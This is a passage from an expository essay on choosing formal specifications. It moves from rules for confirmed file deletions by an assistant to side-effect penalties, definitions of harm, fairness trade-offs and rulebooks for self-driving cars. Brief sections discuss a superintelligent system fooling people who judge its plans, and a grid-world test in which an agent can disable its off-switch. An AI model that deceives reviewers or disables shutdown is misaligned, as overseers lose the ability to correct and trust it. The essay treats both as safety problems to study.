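| SESSION | keeps both uses, but one click covers the whole session | exact | LTL tools apply; a duplicated click does no harm | short in LTL and in English |
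| IMMEDIATE | loses both uses | exact once "step" is clear | LTL tools apply; ten clicks permit at most ten deletions | short in LTL |
| COUNT | loses the single click for several files | exact | ten clicks permit at most ten deletions, but the tools must be able to count | short in English, impossible in LTL |
| RUN | loses the interrupted deletion | exact once "step" is clear | LTL tools apply; no limit on deletions per click | longest of the three LTL formulas |

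All four rules are exact as statements about strings of letters, but what IMMEDIATE and RUN allow also depends on what the assistant's log counts as an event. If the developers begin to log mouse movements, hardly any deletions will come directly after a click, so IMMEDIATE will forbid almost all of them. SESSION and COUNT do not have this weakness, because unrelated events never affect which deletions they allow.

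COUNT compares well with RUN on these criteria. Each loses one ordinary use of "confirmed", but COUNT does not depend on the details of the log, and it limits how much the assistant can delete. The cost calculation ranked RUN higher, but it used the habits of one office, while the explication criteria mostly concern features that a rule has in any office. An engineer who has good records of the people who will use the assistant should give the calculation more weight. The criteria are more useful when she has no such records, or when one rule has to serve many offices.

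#### Several explications of one concept

Sometimes it is right to keep more than one candidate. In Carnap's example, scientists who say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis's probability, given the evidence, exceeds some threshold, or only that the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely than before. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to one in 20, the test confirms the disease in the second sense but not in the first. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two senses, which he had himself confused in parts of the first edition of his book.

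On this view, an explication can be better or worse for a purpose, but not "correct". The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so they disappear when the language improves.

His answer seems weaker for specifications than for science, because an engineer who redefines "confirmed" changes what a program may do with another person's files, whereas biologists took nothing from anybody when they redefined "fish". The engineer may need to redefine the term because the user's own concept has gaps, but she should then tell the user what she has changed.

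### Kuhn on why good criteria do not settle the choice

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gives a similar list of five characteristics of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thinks scientists are right to use them, but that each is imprecise and that they often conflict.

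The choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy shows both difficulties. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the accepted explanation of why stones fall and how pumps work, which required a stationary earth. Copernicus's was simpler in only one sense. It explained the broad pattern of each planet's motion with one circle instead of two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

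Kuhn's "consistency" includes agreement with other accepted theories, and this broader sense is also useful for specifications. Suppose the same assistant sends e-mails, and each click approves one message. A click on a file has the same meaning under COUNT but not under RUN, so under RUN a user who has learned one meaning may wrongly apply it to the other kind of click. The tests on file histories would not reveal this problem.

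Two competent engineers could therefore apply the same criteria and choose differently, without either making a mistake. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria values, since the word suggests that people choose them freely and can legitimately disagree about them. The objection is right about some criteria, such as how well short formulas predict unseen verdicts, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. But whether it matters more that a rule is easy to amend or that it limits the damage from one click depends on what people want from the rule.

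### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

Choosing a rule by its verdicts assumes the verdicts are right, but people's verdicts can be mistaken too. Nelson Goodman considered this problem for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. We reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, and we change a rule if it leads to an inference we cannot accept. He thought this circle was virtuous, and that agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

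John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to first principles. People can therefore start from a general principle as well as from a judgment about a case, and Rawls thought either might need revision.

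The user's verdict on *cdd*, for example, may depend on whether she had selected both files or only one, and no rule about the letters *c*, *d* and *n* can distinguish those cases. Suppose she then proposes the principle that a click covers whatever the dialog asked about. This leads to a version of PER-FILE in which one confirmation can name several files. That version fits her verdict in each case and still protects the thesis.

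She can also use the principle to correct her own views. She has said that a confirmation never expires. The engineer describes a case where she approved deleting a draft in March, rewrote the draft in April, and lost it in May. The dialog referred to the March version, so her principle forbids deleting the rewritten one. If she finds the principle more convincing than her earlier remark, she should withdraw the remark.

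*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form of the method, which systematises one person's judgments, from a wide form, which also considers rival moral views and the arguments for them. Someone using the wide form would ask why a click matters. It may matter because it protects the user from loss, or because the files are hers to dispose of. These reasons conflict if she angrily orders the assistant to delete her thesis, and no list of ordinary cases would have revealed the conflict.

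A common criticism is that someone can reach equilibrium with judgments that are coherent but wrong. Two users may also reach different equilibria. Looking at outcomes partly addresses the first problem. If the user sees from the logs that she restores a third of the files she approves for deletion, she may want to revise her judgments.

### Who chose the rule

The engineer can also have a reason to follow a candidate because of who chose it, even if it is not the best rule. Suppose the user has read COUNT and picked it in the settings, but the engineer's figures suggest that RUN would suit the user better. The engineer may tell the user so, but should not quietly install RUN. The files belong to the user, who may also be clicking freely because she believes that one click can never remove more than one file.

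This reason establishes which rule is in force, but not whether the rule is good, and it is weaker if she misunderstood what she was choosing. The experiment on programmers suggests that such misunderstandings are common. Her authority probably covers only the rule as she understood it, so the engineer should explain COUNT with a case or two before treating her choice as final.

In law, some interpreters have more authority than others, as the dispute over the law enforcement exception in Article 5 of the AI Act shows. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. The guidelines will influence how regulators act, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company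 that has to comply tomorrow has good reason to follow the Commission, but that is not evidence that the Commission has read the text correctly.

### Auditing the specification or judging the cases

Whatever their criteria, people can judge a specification either by reading it or by looking at what it leads to. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple argues for reading, because he expects that a superintelligent system could fool people who judge its plans by their apparent consequences. He thinks people should audit the formal specification, and a verified program should check that the plan satisfies it. He would show people simulated consequences only to help them find safety properties they had forgotten to include.

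He gives two reasons. First, requirements are usually far simpler than the plans that meet them, so people may be able to check a specification when they could not follow the plan. Second, a system that searches for plans people approve of will find plans that look good, whether or not they are good. Auditing the specification avoids this because the search does not target people's approval of a plan.

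The opposing view is that people judge cases better than they judge formulas. Vernie and Grabmair warn that a formalisation that seems sound can give an unjust verdict in a case its drafter did not foresee, and they think that a legal expert can at a glance settle many concrete disagreements, or at least locate them. The experiment on programmers also supports this view, as does G(d → c), whose mistake is easy to miss even though the formula is very short.

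A reviewer who agrees with one verdict has only weak evidence for the rule, because a wrong rule can still give the right verdict, as the gym contract showed. Vernie and Grabmair therefore call such reviews one signal among many.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Dalrymple's worry applies when a system gains from a reviewer's approval. A solver that lists the cases on which COUNT and RUN differ gains nothing from approval, so the user can judge *cdd* and *cnd* without anyone trying to win her over. She is also judging conduct, not how pleasant a result looks. The worry would apply again if an AI drafted the candidates, selected the cases and received a reward when she approved.

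A commenter on Dalrymple's post raises the harder problem of AI-driven persuasion that leaves everybody effectively insane, one of the catastrophes people might want to rule out. To specify it, one would apparently have to know which arguments mislead people about their own values. Dalrymple replies that under his plan a superintelligent system may argue only that its proposal satisfies the specification, which is a factual matter. People would settle the normative arguments while drafting the specification, with the help of AI systems no smarter than humans.

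This reply protects the drafters from manipulation by the superintelligent system, but they still have to find the right formula. They will need cases to do that, because people rarely know all their requirements until they see one violated. Suppose a simulation shows the assistant deleting the thesis after the user approved deleting a draft. If the engineer merely rejects that plan, the search moves on to the next one, which may delete some other file the user never mentioned. Adding PER-FILE to the specification would rule out all such plans at once.

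## A full comparison of rival definitions of side effects and harm

SESSION, COUNT and the other file rules govern a single kind of event. Researchers have also tried to formalise much broader constraints, such as "do your task without disrupting anything else" and "do no harm". For both, they have proposed several consistent definitions, tested them on invented cases and answered one another's objections, so we can see which arguments settled a disagreement.

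### Two measures of a side effect

A side effect is a change to the world that a task did not call for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should not needlessly delete files along the way. Nobody can list every such disruption in advance, so they subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward. At step t it receives

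r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the agent's action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures how far the resulting state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. The agent may still do something irreversible if the task reward outweighs the penalty. It will break eggs to make an omelette, but it will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

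Their choice for d is relative reachability, which measures lost options. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a discount of at most 1. If γᵣ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. Then

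d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where S is the set of all states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state x in S. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as 0.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

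r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The first sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, counting increases and decreases alike. Dividing by the second sum removes the effect of the auxiliary reward functions' scale, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The idea is that an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably also pursue the goal its designers should have given it. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each auxiliary function rewards one state.

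### Sushi, a vase and a box

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- the starting state;
- inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted;
- stepwise inaction, the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only.

One of the tests uses the sushi world, a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. Once the customer eats, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable. An agent that compares the world with its starting state would receive a penalty for this, so it takes the dish off the belt and stops the customer from eating.

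In the vase world, the belt is carrying a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. The agent therefore collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Stepwise inaction avoids both problems. The customer would have eaten the meal regardless of what the agent did at the latest step, so the agent is not penalized for it. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no continuing penalty to avoid.

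The box world tests the measure d. The shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it back. Unreachability, a simpler measure than relative reachability, is 1 − R(s; s′) and depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact baseline, so both routes get the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter one.

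In the table, 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. Relative reachability is the discounted version, and each score is an average over 20 runs.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| unreachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | 0 |
| relative reachability, starting state | 0 | good | good |
| relative reachability, inaction | good | 0 | good |
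| relative reachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | good |

An agent with no penalty does well in the first two worlds, so the penalty causes the failures there. The box world is the only one where a penalty prevents damage. Attainable utility gave much the same pattern as relative reachability. One other combination, relative reachability without a discount under the inaction baseline, passed all three tests. Without a discount, the agent loses no options by rescuing the vase, because it could still break the vase later.

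Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each world and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. The failures are convincing because none of the eight values prevented them. The successes are less convincing, because a designer who could already measure what she wanted would have little need for the penalty.

Stepwise inaction also misses some harms. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, doing nothing would not have saved it, so the agent is not penalized. The fix is to compare the projected future if the agent acts now and then does nothing with the projected future if it does nothing from now on. A car on a winding road is a harder case. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee in it, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

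### Why relative reachability failed two of Turner's tests

Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, including versions of the box and the vase. In one, people are about to switch the agent off, but it can disable the switch. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its attainable utility compared with doing nothing. A penalty on changes in attainable utility in either direction therefore discourages disabling the switch, while a penalty only on decreases does not.

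AUP passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, it failed only the vase test, and when it counted only decreases, it failed only the off-switch test. Relative reachability, run with both of those settings, failed exactly these two tests. This is good evidence that the settings rather than the measure caused its failures, and the researchers expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's settings.

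However, counting increases would penalize a file assistant for the options it gains by recovering a lost thesis, much as if it had destroyed something. The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. When an episode ends, the agent can collect nothing more under any auxiliary goal, so the fraction in the formula is 1. If finishing the task earns 1 point, the agent ends up with 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

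### Ten files that separate the two measures

The two measures agree on all these worlds when they use the same settings, so we need another example to distinguish them. Suppose a folder holds ten files, and the assistant can delete files but never restore them. A state is a list of the files that still exist, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. We use the stepwise inaction baseline, no discount, and averages instead of AUP's scaling.

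Each deletion halves the number of states the assistant can still reach. The first makes 512 states unreachable, for a penalty of 512/1,024, and the last makes only one unreachable.

Under AUP with random goals, each goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, and the assistant's attainable utility for that goal is the highest score among the states it can reach. If it can reach m states, this highest score averages m/(m + 1). The first deletion reduces m from 1,024 to 512, which hardly changes the average. The last deletion reduces m from 2 to 1, which lowers the average from 2/3 to 1/2.

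| Deletion | Relative reachability | AUP, random goals | AUP, one goal per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| fifth | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| tenth | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.1 |

Relative reachability strongly discourages the first deletion and barely discourages the last, while random goals do the reverse. A user who thinks each file matters equally would reject both. The last column, which uses ten auxiliary goals of the form "this file still exists", suits her, but the designer has to know that files are what matters to write those goals, and the general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in the grid worlds. This example suggests that random goals may work much worse when there are many separate things to damage.

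None of these measures depends on whether the user has confirmed a deletion, so they could supplement a rule like PER-FILE but not replace it.

### Side effects since the grid worlds

The scores above are only of historical interest, because they date from 2018 and 2019 and come from very simple learners. But the incentives follow from the formulas, so a more capable agent would have them too. Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical outside toy worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to simple environments, because they require an agent to observe the whole state of the world.

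Later work has kept parts of the design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only negative changes, a choice that failed Turner's off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes much of the guesswork in setting λ, but someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

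*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects, not trained them to avoid side effects. In that paper, training on negative examples did not teach any version of the agent to ask when a request left the intended contact unclear, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a file assistant will learn to ask. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention.

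*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty for agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours that risked this kind of harm, the share that caused it fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). An automatic check that reported later errors seemed to help the agents keep doing favours in safer ways. Because the penalty is defined by a specific harm, it is easier to apply than a general measure but covers much less.

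Judgments about specific cases settled the choice of baseline. Stealing a customer's lunch and putting a rescued vase back in danger are obviously wrong, and the stepwise inaction baseline avoids both. The measured scores confirmed what the formulas already implied. Neither the judgments nor the scores have settled the choice between relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP). The practical argument between them is about computation, since AUP needs one value function per auxiliary goal, while relative reachability must compute reachability between every pair of states.

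### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A side-effect penalty applies whether or not anyone is worse off, while definitions of harm start from the person affected. Philosophers have found these definitions so troublesome that Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the concept. Young argued that no definition can be complete, but even if that is right, some may be better than others.

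Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, formalise the most widely accepted account, on which an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The harm of action a in circumstances x with outcome y is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)).

ā is a default action used for comparison, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have had. The sum runs over that outcome's possible values y\*, each weighted by its probability P given what actually happened. U is the person's utility. If a value would have left the person worse off, its term is 0, so a benefit in one possible case does not cancel harm in another.

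Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments save 80% of patients, so they tie under a specification that ranks treatments by recovery rate.

Counterfactual harm distinguishes the two treatments. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. If those deaths occur regardless of how the disease would have gone, half of those patients would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues give these same figures. Treatment 2 also benefits more patients (40% against 30%), so benefit minus harm is the same for both treatments, a 30-point gain in survival.

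They suggest maximising utility minus λ times harm, where λ now expresses aversion to harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above 0. In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from trial data, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

A trial can't measure this harm, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. It would show 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without, and those rates are compatible with any harm from 0 to 20% for either treatment. The figures of 0 and 10% come from the example's assumptions about how the treatments work. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critical paper with the same main title, stresses that a doctor cannot know in advance whether a particular patient will be harmed in this sense.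 It also compares this definition with an "interventionist" one, under which one of its examples involves no harm.

### The causal account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if

- her outcome is worse than d; and
- for some alternative act, doing this act rather than the alternative caused her outcome rather than a better one.

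To decide whether an action "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, one may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were and ask whether switching to the alternative would have changed the outcome. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person worse off.

This makes a difference to the two treatments, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show in *Quantifying Harm*. They take being cured as the default utility and compare each option with all the others. Every death under Treatment 2 counts as harm, because the treatment caused it, which gives 20%. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, which gives 16%. The same method puts the harm of leaving patients untreated at 46%, because at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of the half who die. (All these figures assume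 that the effects are independent.)

| Option | Survival | Counterfactual harm | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be better than Treatment 2. That follows if the doctor only minimises harm, but Richens's rule also counts the lives saved, and it ranks Treatment 2 above no treatment unless λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object that Treatment 1 gets a positive score although it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. They point out that doctors normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo, not against the best treatment for each individual.

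### Preemption, golf clubs and a drowning soldier

Most of the dispute is about verdicts on short stories. The table gives the verdicts that each side's definition supports.

| Did the act harm the victim? | Counterfactual harm | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have | no in total, yes directly | yes |
| Alice keeps golf clubs that Bob had no claim to | no | no |
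| The same, but holding a club would have deterred a robber | no | yes |
| An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom a sniper would have shot during any attempt | no | yes |
| A doctor follows the guidelines, and the patient dies of a rare allergy to the drug | depends on the default action | yes |
| Alice steals a sum from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same sum | yes, directly | no, if the default is what he had before |

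The robbery is a case of preemption. If Alice had not stolen Bob's clubs, Eve would have, so comparing Bob's outcomes with and without Alice's theft shows no harm. The causal account holds fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him. Bob would then have kept his clubs if not for Alice's theft, so the theft counts as harm. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by counting only the direct path from Alice's act to Bob's loss and ignoring its effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues reply that this lets the modeller choose which paths to count, with no principle for choosing them.

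The golf clubs example shows the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit him. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but nobody would say that Alice harmed him by keeping her own property. Both sides avoid calling this harm by choosing the right default, which can change with the circumstances. Beckers and colleagues give the example of an unpaid tip, which harms an American waiter who relies on tips but not a European one who expects none.

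The soldier case seems to me the most damaging for the causal account. A second sniper shoots the soldier because the officer stays on the bank, but the first sniper would have shot him if the officer had gone in, so he would have died either way. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue attempt succeeds, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of death and therefore as harm. It even counts as strict harm, since a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off. This is the wrong answer, although holding facts fixed gives the right one about Alice's robbery.

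The allergy case is awkward for the definition from Richens and colleagues. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so cannot have harmed anyone. Richens and colleagues answer that the question is about the drug, so the default should be no treatment. That is reasonable, but it means choosing the default after deciding which verdict one wants. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't select a default. Beckers and colleagues, whose definition uses a default utility instead, call its flexibility a feature.

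One pair of stories suggests that some such choice is unavoidable. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob painlessly, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. Many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first, but the two stories have the same causal structure and the same order of outcomes, so a formula that uses only those two features must give the same verdict on both. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. The causal account could get the same verdicts by setting a lower default utility for the shooting.

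### What the exchange about harm settled

Judgments about cases have ruled out the bare test, which counts an act as harming someone if she would have been better off under some other act. By that test, you harm someone by keeping your golf clubs if she would have been better off had you given them to her. Judgments about cases have not decided between the two fuller accounts, since each side can adjust its defaults to fit most new cases. A fair comparison would require both sides to commit to their defaults before seeing the cases.

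Outcome data have not settled which definition of harm is right, because the two sides accept the same survival rates but disagree about which deaths count as harm. Richens and colleagues prove that pursuing any objective based only on circumstances, acts and outcomes will cause needless harm in some changed environment, provided the user cares enough about outcomes. But the theorem assumes their definition of harm, so it cannot be used to show that the definition is right.

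Counterfactual harm is the simpler definition, since it needs only one comparison with one default, and it works for continuous quantities such as drug doses. The causal account requires a search through alternatives and facts to hold fixed. The search time can grow exponentially with the number of variables, though Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to be small. Recent work on AI has used both definitions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the counterfactual one, measuring the share of people who are worse off under an action than they would be under an alternative that is worse on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines both kinds of harm relative to the AI's own model of the world, so a system with a mistaken model could predict no harm from an act that causes a great deal.

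For the file assistant, the choice of definition may depend on the engineer's purpose. Suppose the assistant deletes the thesis a minute before a faulty backup program would have done so. If the engineer is comparing the assistant's possible actions in advance, she needs to know that the file would have been lost anyway. But if she is answering the user's complaint, the causal account gives the verdict the user will expect, because the assistant did delete the thesis.

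## Deciding when no candidate wins

The dispute between the two accounts of harm is unsettled, but a hospital that wants software to compare treatments still has to choose a definition. The engineer with the file assistant may be in a similar position. She has used her figures to rule out COUNT, but SESSION, IMMEDIATE and RUN remain, and nobody can agree on *w*, the number of needless prompts that would be as bad as losing one file. She can require the assistant to satisfy all the candidates at once, rank the constraints, let the assistant keep several candidates under consideration, ask somebody, or leave the decision to a procedure that the people affected accept.

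### Requiring every candidate at once

If a system can satisfy every candidate and still do its job, requiring them all is the safest course. For the four file rules, this means obeying IMMEDIATE and accepting its needless prompts, which a user whose folder contains her thesis may find worthwhile.

With other constraints, no useful system can satisfy all the candidates. The best-known example concerns scores that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examines several definitions of fairness between groups, two of which conflict. Predictive parity requires that people with a high-risk rating reoffend at the same rate in every group. Error rate balance requires that every group has the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating) and the same false negative rate (the share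 of reoffenders without one). Each is a reasonable way to spell out "treat the groups alike", but an identity links them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have different base rates but the same PPV (0.8) and the same FNR (0.2).

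| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 200 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 of 500 | 50 of 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |

A non-reoffender in group A is three times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in group B. The court could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by rating another 100 non-reoffenders high-risk, but then only 57% of the people rated high-risk in group B would reoffend. Both definitions can hold if the base rates are equal, or if the score never rates a non-reoffender high-risk. A score that rates nobody high-risk also violates neither definition, but it doesn't help the court identify who is likely to reoffend.

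This conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the score satisfies predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's published data and found that both sides' figures were correct. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The error rates also differ at the higher cutoff preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low.

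The identity proves that the definitions cannot all be met, but not which one to give up. That choice depends on what the court does with the score. In Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing, if a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A serve on average 1.6 months longer than those in group B, which is a strong reason to care about error rates. If the rating instead brings extra help, a false positive may benefit the person rated, and the argument for equal false positive rates is weaker.

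### Ranking the constraints by priority

When constraints conflict, designers can decide in advance which should take priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they did this for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, so a car that has to break a rule can break it as little as possible. The rule against hitting people, for example, might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rules are also ranked by priority, though some pairs may stay unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less.

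In one experiment, a stationary vehicle partly blocks a car's lane. The car can squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. It squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses the boundary if clearance ranks higher. If the designers leave the two rules unranked, both manoeuvres are acceptable.

Another experiment shows that ranking collisions by fault can lead to a faster crash. It makes the planning software detect two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gives it more distance to brake. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving against the traffic, which leaves the car blameless but makes it crash at a higher speed.

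A strict ranking also allows no compromise between rules. In *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), a car can't arrive on time because a parked vehicle occupies its destination. The car still leaves its lane to get closer, because arrival ranks above lane keeping. Suppose the file assistant's two rules are "delete no unwanted files" and "send no needless prompts". If the file rule ranks higher, IMMEDIATE is best, even if it takes a million prompts to save one file. If the prompt rule ranks higher, SESSION is best. Neither order makes RUN best, although RUN has the lowest cost when *w* is between 7/3 and 9.

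*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) reduces this problem by giving each rule a threshold. A violation counts only to the extent that its risk exceeds the threshold, so lower rules can determine the choice once the top rule is close enough to satisfied. If the engineer tolerates up to 50 unwanted deletions in 10,000 sessions, IMMEDIATE (no deletions) and RUN (40) both satisfy the rule about files, and RUN wins because it needs fewer prompts. Any threshold from 40 to 114 leads to RUN. The engineer still has to choose a number, but users may find it easier to discuss how many lost files they would tolerate than how many prompts a file is worth.

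The four file rules only prohibit deletions, so there is no conflict between them for a ranking to resolve. The ranking starts to matter when the engineer adds a rule that requires action, such as "finish the job". If COUNT ranks above finishing the job and RUN ranks below it, the assistant breaks RUN whenever doing so helps it finish and COUNT permits the deletion.

Another way to resolve conflicts is to write exceptions into the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a ban on crossing a solid line, with an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. An exception is narrower than a priority, so it is less likely to allow a violation that the rule writers never considered, but they have to anticipate every case that needs an exception.

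Censi and colleagues estimate that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. They consider every priority between groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. They also think the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set by regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

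The assistant could instead remain uncertain about which candidate is right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted. They assume that she probably wrote something that works well in the situations she had in mind. If R* is the reward she really wants, the probability that she writes R̃ is proportional to

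exp(β × the average R* that a robot following R̃ earns in the training environment),

where β measures how reliable she is as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible R*.

In their test, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and keep off the grass. Her training map contains dirt and grass, and she forgets that the robot might meet lava. Any reward or penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on that map, so the robot stays uncertain about lava. It chooses a route that does well even under the worst of several plausible reward functions. In simple versions of the test, this robot reliably avoids the lava, while a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. The cautious robot does less well when it identifies terrain with a classifier that sometimes mistakes lava for the target.

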